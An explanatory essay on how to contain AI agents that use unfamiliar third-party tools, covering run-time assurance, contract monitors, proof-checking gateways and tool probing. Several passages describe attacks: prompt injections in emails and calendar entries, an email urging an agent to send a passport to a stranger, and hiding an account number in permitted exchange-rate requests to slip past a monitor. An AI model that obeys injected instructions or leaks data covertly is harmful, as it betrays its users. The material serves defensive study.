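Farming, trucking and medicine each began with a particular activity. The baler's engineers could ask what might go wrong while a tractor pulls it across a field. An agent that only pays invoices is similar, since its designers know what data it holds, whom it pays and what a mistake would cost. A shared list of hazards is about as plausible for such an agent as for baling, and banks or accounting firms could draw one up together.

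A general-purpose assistant has no such activity. It may book a flight, summarize medical records and edit a company's website in the same afternoon. A file-reading tool is harmless when the assistant is planning a holiday but may leak secrets when it is working on a merger. The hazard depends on the combination of tool, data and task, so a registry cannot assign a fixed hazard to the tool.

Companies could still build the list in pieces by agreeing on types for common services, such as exchange rates, calendars and bank transfers, and on what each must guarantee. A few dozen types might cover most of what agents do, but this is a guess, because the registry studies did not count calls. Each piece would need its own group of experts, and ENSEMBLE needed almost four years for one kind of cooperation between one kind of vehicle.

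Separate lists would still miss some interactions between tools. Specialists in calendars and specialists in programming tools could each write a thorough list without considering that a calendar entry might carry instructions to the programming tool. Unlike the laser and the anaesthesia machine, the tools that a general-purpose assistant combines may have no single group of experts who use them together.

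Responsibility is also unsettled. In the baler example, whoever supplies the automated application is responsible for the whole combination. For an assistant, the responsible party could be the maker of the model, the maker of the host application, the employer who approved the servers, or the user who asked for the task. An industry could assign responsibility by convention without listing any hazards, which would at least give someone a reason to look for them.

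### Laws that rely on a list

Some legislation already treats changes that a manufacturer has foreseen differently from those it has not. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, and a new one after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes that were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and are described in the technical documentation. More generally, the Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

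Under the 2024 text, these rules apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants would. Suppose the screening agent finds a new registry tool that scores applicants' writing and disadvantages non-native speakers. The provider had not planned for this tool, and it affects compliance, so the agent would arguably need a new assessment in the middle of its task. Article 25(4) is a more basic obstacle because it requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies tools used in it, with an exemption for most free and open-source tools. An agent that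 picks an unfamiliar commercial server cannot easily meet that condition.

The United States has had a comparable rule for medical devices since December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer may make the changes in it without a new submission. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, completed in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. It advises manufacturers to include only a limited number of specific changes that they can verify, and the device must keep its intended use.

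Neither rule necessarily requires naming every future partner. A plan might allow a monitoring program to work with any oximeter whose readings stay within a stated error of a reference device. Like a ConSert's demand, this would cover oximeters that do not exist yet. A plan to use any tool that appears in a public registry would be much harder to approve, because the manufacturer could not say in advance what the tool does, and so could not say how to test it.

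## Can a system limit the effects of an unknown tool instead of recognising the tool?

A company can decide what its agent may do with any tool in a public registry, even though nobody can describe in advance what every tool there will do. It could let the invoice agent send money only to registered suppliers and send invoices only to its document reader, and block everything else. The engineers would then list allowed effects instead of tools or types of tool. An effect is any change a call makes or any information it passes on, whether or not the tool's description mentions it. If such a list protects the company whatever the tool is, the agent can use a new tool as soon as it appears in the registry.

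### Trusted limits around an untrusted function

Aircraft engineers call this idea run-time assurance. A simple component that they have checked thoroughly monitors a complicated one that they cannot check, and takes over if necessary. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, 2021) traces the name to 1998.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explained the principle of "using simplicity to control complexity" with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved the slow one correct but cannot prove the fast one correct. They put the fast program behind a small verified component that lets it move the items in a list but not add, remove or change any. When the fast program finishes, the component checks the order in one pass. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts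 the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and it would still be correct if a person did the fast program's job by hand.

A flight computer often cannot tell whether a steering command is correct, but it can calculate whether a simpler controller could still recover the aircraft afterwards. Under Sha's rule, the computer rejects a command that might lead to instability and executes any other. Similarly, the Boeing 777's sophisticated main controller should stay within the limits that a second controller can handle. The second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years.

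The general design has a monitor, a backup controller and a switch. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the component that they supervise could be complex software, a neural network or a human pilot. Suppose a drone must not leave its permitted area, and the backup controller can bring it to a halt. If v is the drone's speed, t the delay before braking starts and b the braking rate, the monitor must act at this distance from the edge:

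d = v·t + v² / (2·b)

A drone flying at 15 metres per second, with a delay of 1 second and braking at 3 m/s², travels 52.5 metres before it stops. The formula doesn't include the autopilot, so the manufacturer can replace the autopilot without changing the limit. Engineers still need to know how the drone stops, so the formula includes its braking.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021; first edition 2017) made this approach an industry standard. It lets manufacturers use components whose source code they cannot obtain, and upgrade them after certification with little change to the approval. An agent using registry tools is in a similar position, since it often cannot see their code and their operators may change them at any time.

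Under the standard, designers need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe in every situation where the untrusted function will operate. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if either is missing, designers must build it or forbid operation in that situation. This is a cautious application of the closed-world rule. The trusted parts must meet the level of rigour that the untrusted function would otherwise have needed.

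*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) later showed that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the backup controller is safe. In one case study, neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands to groups of F-16 aircraft, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on Simplex because testing and verification before use leave a gap in open environments.

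A faulty autopilot endangers an aircraft by moving it, so a flight monitor can detect the danger from the aircraft's position and speed, usually in time to recover. If the invoice agent copies an invoice to somebody else's server, this changes nothing that the company can measure, and the company cannot retrieve the copy. Limits on an agent therefore have to take effect before the call.

### Rules for tool calls

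Some designers build such limits into the application that offers the tools. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, describe a gateway that denies every request unless the application's operator has allowed it. The agent sees a tool only if it holds all the permissions, or scopes, that the tool requires:

visible tools for agent a = { t : required scopes of t ⊆ scopes of a, and the policy allows t }

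A call that would change data normally produces only a draft for a person to approve, much as the invoice agent prepares payments for a clerk under its default guarantee. An optional check blocks the draft from being carried out if the relevant records have changed since it was created.

Zhu and colleagues' protocol protects an application from agents, but the invoice agent needs protection from an application, the converter. The operator of that tool would run the converter's gateway and decide how risky the tool is. Zhu and colleagues state that the protocol cannot guarantee safety against a malicious gateway administrator. The company therefore needs a gate on its own side.

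Several research systems take this approach. Progent enforces programmable rules about an agent's privileges, FORGE checks each call against rules about what has already happened, and CaMeL keeps untrusted data away from the part of the agent that plans. All three need someone to write the rules, and Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) object in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that this person must foresee every situation in which a permitted action could cause harm. For example, it is easy to define a car crash but much harder to list all the situations in which braking or steering would lead to one.

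### A proof for every call

An alternative is to specify only what must remain true and require the agent to prove that each call keeps it true. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can act outside it only through an agreed set of tools. With each call it submits a proof in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. The Airlock works out what has to be proved, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The untrusted agent does the difficult part, because finding a proof can be hard but checking one is easy.

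In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent, which may favour hotels that pay the agency. Three clauses must hold at every instant:

spent ≤ 2,000 euros ∧ the passport has gone only to the consulate ∧ every booked hotel has a rating of at least 7

The rating comes from a language model with a fixed prompt, which both sides choose when they sign. The Airlock holds the passport and a 300-euro fee. It pays the agency once the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa is granted. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

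The agent in the example tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists. It asks for a rating and receives a 5, and when it asks again it gets the same recorded answer. It then books a hotel rated 8 for 900 euros. Later it downloads an email that tells it to send the passport to a stranger's address, and the Airlock rejects the call to send it too. The agent also tries to collect the fee before the visa arrives, but fails. The Airlock rejects these calls because they break the clauses, so it does not have to detect the commission or recognise the email as an attack.

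Each proof concerns a model of the tool. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that a call with input i in situation s could lead to situation s′, and let C be the clauses. In simplified form, the agent must prove:

(there is an s′ with D(i, s, s′)) ∧ (for every s′, D(i, s, s′) → C(s′))

The second part covers every outcome the model allows, including partial results and failures. A booking request states the most the hotel may charge, including fees. After the 900-euro booking, the agent can prove that a request for up to 1,100 euros is safe, but not one for 1,101. The proof must hold in every situation that fits what the agent can see, and it must allow for changes while the Airlock checks it.

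The first part prevents one version of the closed-world error. If a tool's model contained no outcomes, the claim that every outcome is safe would be automatically true, and the Airlock would let the tool do anything. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore require the model to contain at least one outcome. The model can still be incomplete, however. If it omits a dangerous outcome, the agent can prove that all the others are safe.

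They proved that the clauses hold from the start of the contract to its end for every possible agent, including a malicious one, and formalized their results in Lean. The theorem depends on several assumptions about everything other than the agent:

- **Coverage:** the model of each tool includes every situation that a call can actually produce. This fails if, for instance, another booking on the same account can arrive during the call and the model leaves it out.
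- **Fidelity:** the Airlock's records continue to describe the world correctly. If a hotel ignores the agreed maximum and adds a tax of 40 euros, the records may show 2,000 euros when the family has paid 2,040.
- **Adequacy:** the clauses are enough to protect what the parties care about. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel, but not matching dates, permits a useless trip.
- **Isolation:** the agent cannot act on the outside world except through the Airlock.

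The checker, the Airlock's software and its built-in control routine must also work correctly. Replacing a tool requires a new argument, but replacing the agent does not. Proof-Carrying Contracts therefore solve nearly the reverse of the invoice agent's problem. They control an untrusted agent that uses tools somebody has vouched for, whereas the invoice agent is not malicious but has found a tool that nobody has vouched for.

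The proposal has also not been tested in practice. Ciliberto and colleagues say a trial would have to measure whether contracts capture what people intend, whether agents find proofs in time, and how much overhead the whole process adds. Finding proofs may be easier than capturing intent, since many of the proofs involve only routine arithmetic and language models now find formal proofs at scale. No machine can check whether a contract is missing a clause that people intended.

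### Rules about the whole sequence of calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that requires less of the agent. It sits between the agent and its tools and keeps a record, or trace, of the agent's calls. It compares each new call with rules about the whole sequence, so it can require one call before another or limit how often the agent uses a tool. A small program evaluates the rules, so the agent doesn't have to prove anything.

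A ContrAgent contract has three parts, (V, φ_A, φ_G). V is a set of yes-or-no tests that the program can carry out on the trace, such as whether the agent has called the refund tool. The assumption φ_A describes what the agent's surroundings must provide, and the guarantee φ_G describes what the agent must do in return. The agent satisfies the contract if its trace makes φ_A → φ_G true. For a shop that allows refunds of up to 42 dollars after approval, the guarantee could be:

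φ_G = (¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)

U means "until" and G means "always", so there must be no refund until there has been an approval, and every refund must be within the limit. The contract has one of three values at each step:

- FAIL if the agent has broken the guarantee beyond repair and the assumption may still hold.
- IDLE if the assumption has failed beyond repair, so that the guarantee no longer applies.
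- ACTIVE in all other cases.

ContrAgent blocks the first event that would change a contract's value from ACTIVE. If the agent proposes a 50-dollar refund, the value changes to FAIL, and ContrAgent blocks the refund and gives the agent an explanation. ContrAgent can't use blocking to enforce a rule that a confirmation must follow every refund, because the agent could always send the confirmation later. It can only remind the agent and record a failure if the session ends without a confirmation.

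An assumption resembles a demand in a ConSert. A partner's certificate has to guarantee that a demand is met, whereas ContrAgent looks for evidence in the trace that an assumption holds. It can therefore supervise calls to a tool that has no certificate, but it cannot test anything that does not appear in the trace.

The researchers tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven areas such as banking and healthcare. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and was given 40 tasks in each area. Success is the share of permitted tasks it completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks it did not complete.

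| Method | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

Written instructions made the agent refuse many tasks that it should have completed, and their safety fell from 94 to 45 per cent with a weaker model. ContrAgent's safety stayed at 98 per cent, although success fell to 68 per cent because the weaker model was worse at the tasks.

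These figures measure how well the program enforces rules that the benchmark supplies. A different experiment shows the effect of an incomplete list. Xiao and colleagues ran their rules over 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had done something forbidden, and the rules caught 75.1 per cent. Perfect information about the most influential test would have raised this only to 75.4 per cent. They attribute the misses to gaps in what the rules cover, even though the procedures were written down and the tools were known.

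The AgentDojo benchmark comes closer to the problem of unfamiliar tools. Attackers hide instructions in emails, calendar entries and search results, and the researchers replayed recorded runs to see which calls ContrAgent would have blocked. ContrAgent treated any value that came from a tool as untrusted, and blocked a call with side effects if its target was such a value and was not among the task's legitimate targets. Across 22 models, this reduced the attack success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent and wrongly blocked 0.8 per cent of harmless work. Rules learned from the attacks reduced the success rate to 1.7 per cent, but that result means little because the researchers tested the rules on the same attacks.

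However, the program took its list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's own record of the correct actions for each task. A company would have to supply that list itself. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82 per cent involved no harmful tool call, such as those that merely distracted the agent. In the rest, the agent made a harmful call with values that were legitimate in themselves.

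### The invoice agent with limited effects

The company could apply the same principle to its invoice agent by listing who may receive which data:

Allowed = { (invoice, document reader), (payment order, bank), (two currency codes and a date, anyone) }

Ciliberto and colleagues show that, for a simple sending tool, the agent's proof then reduces to checking whether the pair of document and recipient is in the list. If the agent tries to send an invoice to the converter that accepts whole invoices, the call fails because the pair (invoice, converter) is not in the list. The agent can still send the converter two currency codes and a date. A ConSert would either have excluded the converter because of its type or let it receive everything.

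The engineers had not foreseen that an exchange-rate service might collect invoices, but they only had to work out from the task who needs to see an invoice. The method does not require this step, though. If they had written clauses only for the three hazards on their original list (the wrong amount, the wrong recipient and a second payment), the agent could have proved that sending the invoice to the converter breaks none of them. The Airlock requires a proof for every call but permits any effect that no clause restricts. To protect the invoices, the company has to write its data clause as a list of what is allowed.

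A false exchange rate is different because the payment depends on it. The company could require any new rate to be within 2 per cent of yesterday's rate from a trusted source. On an invoice worth 10,000 euros at yesterday's rate, the converter could then shift the payment by at most 200 euros. The rule limits the damage without establishing that the converter is accurate.

Permitted calls can also carry hidden information. A request that names two of 150 currencies and one of 365 dates can take about 8 million forms, so an agent under an attacker's control could encode a 20-digit account number in three requests. ContrAgent's check on untrusted values would not detect this, because it compares values and does not track information that a model has rewritten. Even legitimate requests reveal information such as which currencies the company pays in and on which days.

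If another company hosts the agent's language model, that company also receives every invoice the agent reads, without any tool call. Ciliberto and colleagues advise the parties to decide whether the host is an intended recipient and, if not, to run the model on a suitably protected machine.

### After the data has left

The document reader needs whole invoices to do its job. If it is a remote service and its operator starts keeping copies, every call still satisfies the list, and nothing on the company's side can prevent the copying. In Ciliberto and colleagues' model, a failed delivery does not undo a disclosure. Xiao and colleagues note that ContrAgent can withhold a tool's answer from the agent but cannot reverse what the tool did to produce it. Compensation under a contract may cover some of the loss, but only after the harm and only if the company finds out.

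Cryptography does not close this gap either. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching a compact mathematical proof to an agent's action, so that others can check that the action meets a formal condition without repeating the computation or trusting the agent. An operator could use a similar proof to show that a converted amount follows from an agreed formula, but the proof would not show that the operator deleted the invoice, because copying the input does not change the calculation. Gabbay also points out that a valid certificate does not prove that the condition was the right one.

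A tool that runs on the company's own computer is easier to contain. The company can run the package in a sandbox without network access, where it can read the invoice but cannot send it anywhere. This would have stopped the PDF tool that Shi and colleagues found uploading files to an external service. The company could sandbox any registry entry that comes as a package, although a package that needs the internet would not work there. If an entry offers only a remote connection, the company can control what data it sends but not what happens to the data afterwards.

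### What is still on a list

The reasoning behind both designs comes down to a chain of inclusions. For a tool t, let E(t) be the effects it can really have, M(t) the effects in its model, and P the effects the company permits:

E(t) ⊆ M(t) ⊆ P

A program can check the second inclusion by comparing two written descriptions. Checking the first, the coverage assumption, requires knowledge of the tool. Shi and colleagues' test for undeclared effects looked for failures of this assumption, with the tool's description in place of the model. The chain also doesn't protect against anything harmful that P contains.

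| What the engineers need | ConSert | Limits on effects |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the partner | A certificate in terms of an agreed service type | A model of what each tool can do |
| Knowledge of danger | A list of hazards | A list of permitted effects, or clauses that must stay true |
| When information is missing | A missing reading counts as false, but an overlooked hazard goes unchecked | A call outside the rules fails, but an effect outside the model goes unchecked |
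| Fallback | The default guarantee | Refuse the call or end the contract |

A list of effects is probably easier to maintain than a list of partners, because the registry keeps growing but most new servers presumably do familiar things such as reading a record, sending a message or moving money. A clause about payments applies to a new payment tool as soon as someone has modelled the tool. Nobody has measured how often a new tool has a new kind of effect.

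Clauses can also cover combinations that nobody has examined. The tool that copies bank details from new invoices into the supplier register was dangerous only together with the transfer tool. A clause that permits payment only to accounts a clerk has entered would block the fraud, whichever tool wrote to the register. The engineers would not have to study every pair of tools, but they would have to realise that the origin of an account number matters. In the operating theatre, a list that considers laser light and enriched oxygen separately permits both, and so allows the fire.

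A list of permitted effects, like a list of hazards, is hardest to write for a general-purpose assistant, and someone would have to set new limits for each task. Users could do this by approving individual calls, but then they lose much of the benefit of delegating.

### A model for a tool found minutes ago

Ciliberto and colleagues allow a model to include outcomes that never occur, as long as it leaves out none that do, so a company can write one without knowing how the tool works. The most pessimistic model of an unfamiliar remote service would be that it may return any answer and may show anyone whatever it receives. The company could write this model once and apply it to every such service, including those that do not exist yet. The model would also remain true if the operator changed the service, since it already assumes the worst about the data. For example, the invoice converter fits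 this model both before and after its operator starts keeping copies.

However, the agent can use such tools only with information that may become public, and only for answers that it can check or that do little harm if wrong. This suits exchange rates, weather forecasts and train times. It rules out the tool that checks invoices for tax errors, because that tool cannot work without the invoices. The model also applies only if the service has no other connection to the company. If an employee has logged in to a calendar service, for example, the service can change the company's appointments regardless of what the agent sends it.

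To do more with a new tool, the agent needs a more precise model of what the tool does, and someone must be able to answer for that model. The publisher could supply one, but an operator who collects invoices would leave that out. A language model could derive one from the source code, if the code is available. But Shi and colleagues' automatic comparison of code and descriptions missed some mismatches, so an agent using a similar method would sometimes accept a false model. Many of those errors would be harmless, but a publisher who wanted to hide something might escape detection more often than a careless developer.

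Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusing models instead of writing them on the spot. Their modules each combine a tool with its model and a proof that the two agree under stated conditions. A payment module, for instance, records every payment order before sending it, so no order is missing from the records even if the connection fails. Different companies could use the module with different budgets. The proof depends on conditions outside the software, for example that nobody else can issue orders with the same credentials. The parties record whether they have proved each remaining assumption, made someone responsible for it, reduced the risk by testing or monitoring, or accepted the risk.

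Xiao and colleagues can also reuse the same library of rules with any agent that uses the same tools, because the rules concern tool calls and not the inside of a language model. They use a language model to draft rules from policy documents and to translate the formulas back into plain language for people to review. They leave the reliability of fully automatic drafting to future work.

Both answers suit banks, booking systems and other services that many companies use for years, because somebody has time to study the service and its operator has a reason to accept responsibility. A tool that an agent found minutes ago has no module, and its publisher may be only a verified account name. If a person has to review the model first, the agent must wait, just as it would for the tool to be added to an approved list. Until then, the agent can't send invoices to the tax-checking tool, and a clerk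 checks them by hand.

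## Can hazards be identified at runtime?

If software could, in the minutes before the first call, work out what might go wrong with a new tool, the agent would hardly have to wait for the tool to be reviewed. Safety engineers discussed this idea for machines before today's agents existed, and language models have since made it easier to try.

### Four levels of safety work at runtime

Trapp and Schneider sorted the safety work that could move to runtime into four levels. In 2017, Rushby restated the levels according to what each system can guarantee when it is connected to another.

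| Trapp and Schneider's name | Rushby's reading | Work left for runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates at runtime | Each system is safe in any surroundings, so the combination is safe too | Almost none |
| Safety cases at runtime | Each system is safe if its assumptions about its surroundings hold | Software exchanges the systems' models and safety arguments and proves that each system meets the other's assumptions |
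| Verification and validation at runtime | The systems do not meet all of each other's assumptions | Software builds a wrapper or monitor that blocks the troublesome cases |
| Hazard analysis and risk assessment at runtime | The combination may have a hazard that neither system has alone | Software finds the hazard, then builds the monitor |

Trapp and Schneider considered only certificates and safety cases feasible at runtime. Rushby thought verification was feasible too, because a NATO framework for connecting systems anticipated it and SRI had built a prototype. Rushby considered hazard analysis at runtime merely conceivable.

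Rushby gave Trapp and Schneider's own work as an example of safety cases at runtime. This fits ConSerts, because their guarantees depend on demands. Digital Dependability Identities, which Schneider and colleagues proposed in 2015, belong at the same level but contain much more. Each is a machine-readable "living" safety case that holds a component's safety requirements, the arguments that the component meets them, and evidence such as fault trees. The maker issues it with the product and keeps it up to date while the product is in use.

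Under this plan, a central registry would hold the identities of systems already in the field, with trade secrets protected, so that a manufacturer could check a new product against them. Each machine would also carry its own identity and evaluate that identity when connecting to another system. Schneider and colleagues called ConSerts an "embryonic" version because they cover only safety and only the moment of connection.

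A Digital Dependability Identity can include a hazard analysis, but people do that analysis before the product goes on sale. The identity therefore does not reach the level of hazard analysis at runtime, though it could supply the data for such an analysis. Companies would have to agree to publish that data, and most of the medical device makers that Yilmaz and colleagues surveyed were unwilling to do so.

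### Rushby's search for hazards

Rushby's argument starts from the observation that runtime assurance replaces human work with search. To prove that one system meets another's assumptions, software searches for a proof. To build a monitor, it guesses a design, tries to verify it, and uses any counterexample to improve the next guess. Rushby proposed to treat hazard analysis as a search as well:

1. Each system comes with a model of its behaviour, a model of what it could contribute to a hazard, and a safety argument.
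2. When two systems meet, they exchange these, and software combines them with a model of their shared environment.
3. A program called a solver searches the combination. It follows HAZOP, a method that applies guide words such as "missing", "late" and "small" to each flow of data, material or energy.
4. If the search finds a new hazard, software generates a wrapper or monitor that excludes the behaviour leading to it.
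5. Software then puts together a safety argument for the combination, which is in effect a proof.

For the laser and the anaesthesia machine, the models need only three statements:

laser → source of energy

anaesthesia machine → possibly large flow of oxygen

source of energy ∧ large flow of oxygen → possible fire

The solver looks for a situation that satisfies all the statements and contains a harm, and here it finds the fire. The models can stay abstract because the analysis only needs to show that a fire could start, not when it would. According to Rushby, solvers had recently become good at searching such models.

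A solver also has an advantage over people because it examines improbable events as thoroughly as common ones. Catastrophic failures are so rare that most designers never see one, and many analysts therefore dismiss scenarios that need an improbable event. Rushby cited a NASA study in which such events were a significant cause of real failures.

Rushby had never built such models and knew of nobody who had. The proposal was to start with medical devices, whose environment is limited to the human body and the room around it, and to have the whole industry maintain the environment model. Whenever an accident revealed a new hazard, somebody would add it to the shared model.

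The environment model is therefore also a list, but it lists ways that harm arises instead of dangerous products, which makes it far more general. If 20 types of device are sources of energy and 10 can release oxygen, the single rule about fire covers 200 pairs, including pairs that nobody has considered together. A device that goes on sale next year falls under the rule as soon as its maker declares it a source of energy.

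The invoice agent would benefit in the same way from this rule:

confidential data ∧ recipient outside the company → possible disclosure

The converter's input format shows that it accepts whole invoices, and its address shows that an outsider runs it, so a search would flag the danger the engineers overlooked.

The closed-world error can still occur in two ways. If the environment model has no rule for a type of harm, the solver reports no hazard, just as it would if the system were safe. The search also fails if a maker leaves out a property, such as the heat an overloaded computer gives off. Before language models began to act on text, few people would have written a rule about calendar entries that contain instructions for a code-running tool. Rushby's own software example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, has the same weakness. Within a day of Tay's release in 2016, users had trained it to post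 racist messages. Rushby hoped a near-universal model could one day warn developers of such abuse in advance, but was sure only that Tay could be added to the model afterwards.

### Rating hazards that are already known

Fraunhofer IESE has developed a method called dynamic risk assessment, which estimates how dangerous the current situation is. This is narrower than hazard analysis at runtime. Schneider and colleagues describe the method as the counterpart of ConSerts, which determine what a system can safely do at the moment.

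Their framework SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment) uses a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Engineers choose the features that affect the risk of a driving manoeuvre, such as road layout, lighting, weather and the behaviour of other road users, and build the network from expert knowledge, data or both. On the road, a program reads these features and assigns a risk class to the vehicle's planned manoeuvre. The vehicle can then adjust, for example by keeping a longer distance.

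Suppose a truck follows another too closely. On a clear motorway, the chance that the leader brakes hard within the next minute might be 1 per cent, and the chance that the follower then fails to stop in time might be 10 per cent, so the risk of a collision is 0.1 per cent. In fog near an exit, those chances might be 5 and 40 per cent, which makes the risk 2 per cent, or twenty times as high. A vehicle without this estimate would have to assume the higher risk everywhere.

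But if the network has no variable for animals, a deer on the road changes neither figure. Schneider and colleagues state that people must decide at design time which features to observe, how to project them into the future and how to rate the result. The framework in *ReSonAte* (2021) also takes its hazards from design-time analysis. Its risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds on average, so computing speed doesn't prevent such methods from finding new hazards.

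### Language models as hazard analysts

Rushby's search needs formal models, which few manufacturers and hardly any tool publishers write. Language models can start from ordinary prose and diagrams. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, tried this with ChatGPT on three increasingly complex versions of a simple system. A human analyst asked ChatGPT for possible causes of hazards and judged the answers. According to a summary in Siddique's *The Competence Shadow* (2026), 64 per cent of the responses contained useful information.

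Results are worse when the model works alone. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested four models by giving them the same piping diagram of a plant and asking for complete HAZOP worksheets. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity to an expert-prepared worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. The most productive model wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet, of which at most 13 were valid. The worksheets cost as little as 1.1 cents each.

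Other studies used STPA, a method in which analysts describe a system as controllers issuing commands and work out when giving or withholding each command would be unsafe. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a model listed 50 unsafe commands and 50 accident scenarios, and people judged 78 per cent of the commands and 98 per cent of the scenarios correct and useful. But the engineers had supplied the first two steps of the analysis, which include naming the hazards. The example also came from the method's published handbook, which the model may have seen in training. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out stand-alone analyses and found weaknesses in both.

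The most detailed test comes from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) collects 3,000 cases that certified engineers had analysed under ISO 26262. All concern one malfunction, unintended acceleration, in different situations. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, had to describe the danger in a given situation and rate the risk.

The models were good at naming the people at risk, scoring close to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 in most set-ups. Their best score for tracing how the malfunction would lead to harm in that particular situation was 0.20. This may be partly due to the reference answers. In one printed example, the experts mention a downhill road, but the summary of the situation mentions only an urban one.

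The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on macro-F1 for the integrity level, a measure that gives rare and common levels equal weight. Two engineers working independently agreed on about 90 per cent of their annotations. When the models reasoned step by step, they gave the lowest rating, which requires no special safety measures, to 41 per cent of the cases that needed such measures, compared with 15 per cent without step-by-step reasoning.

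*SAFARI* gave the models the malfunction and the hazard, so they only had to work out the consequences. An agent that meets an unknown tool must find the hazard itself, which is harder. The studies also mostly measure how many of a model's suggestions are right, whereas safety depends on how many real hazards it misses. Fraunhofer IKS did consider completeness when it tested a workflow in which the model writes a system description for people to review before it is asked for hazards. In a manufacturing example, this gave better results than simply asking a model, but the list was still less complete than one by experts alone.

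Hazard identification is especially likely to be incomplete when hazards arise from a combination of conditions. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models on readings from several sensors. When one reading exceeded its limit, the models recognised it in at least 97.5 per cent of cases. When several readings were high but each was below its limit, none of the models gave a precautionary warning. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which are now old, and stronger ones may do better.

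Software can reduce the dependence on a model's memory. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and STPA's four types of error. The model has to fill each slot with an unsafe command or explain why none applies. Five controllers with four commands each produce 80 slots, and the model cannot skip one by forgetting it. Across five companies' models, the analyses contained between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. But a model also draws up the list of controllers and commands, so the tool has no slots for a controller that the model overlooked.

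These results do not rule out using a model for the invoice agent. Its hazard is simpler than those in a chemical plant, and a current model would probably identify the risk of disclosure from the phrase "accepts whole invoices" in a tool's description. But the converter's operator could easily leave out that phrase and describe only the conversion.

### Testing a tool before trusting it

A more direct approach is to call the tool with invented data and see what it does. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, built a layer between the agent and its MCP servers that does this in three stages:

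- Before the first real call, a language model writes test calls from the tool's description. It then judges whether each response fits the description and rejects the server if too many do not.
- During real calls, the tool runs in isolation, so it cannot do lasting damage, and the layer records what it does, such as which files it changes.
- Afterwards, the model periodically compares the accumulated records with those of harmless servers.

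In tests with 76 malicious servers and six language models, agents withstood about 10 per cent of attacks on average without this protective layer and 95 per cent with it. Zhou and colleagues also report that the layer rarely rejected harmless servers.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of a tool that matches a trusted tool's description but behaves differently. When a company first approves a tool, ProbeID stores the tool's responses to a set of test calls. Before later use, it sends a secret random selection of these calls to every candidate and chooses the one whose responses are closest to the stored ones, ignoring details such as timestamps. If no candidate is close enough, or two are about equally close, it chooses none.

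Chen and colleagues calculated how many test calls suffice. Let N be the number of candidates, δ the accepted chance of a wrong choice, and γ the margin, which measures how much further from the record the wrong tools' responses are on average (at most 1). The number of test calls m must satisfy:

m > (2 / γ²) · ln(2N / δ)

With a margin of 0.5 and a 5 per cent chance of error, 48 calls are enough for ten candidates and 67 for a hundred. An attacker therefore gains little by registering many copies. Detecting a subtle difference takes many more calls, about 1,200 for ten candidates at a margin of 0.1.

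In a test with eight impostors for each genuine tool, ProbeID chose correctly 95.6 per cent of the time, while methods that read descriptions did hardly better than chance. In a trial with an agent, ProbeID reduced the number of tasks affected by a replaced tool from 15 of 16 to 9. Chen and colleagues also repeatedly tested 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks. The responses of seven tools changed even though the users had fixed the version number.

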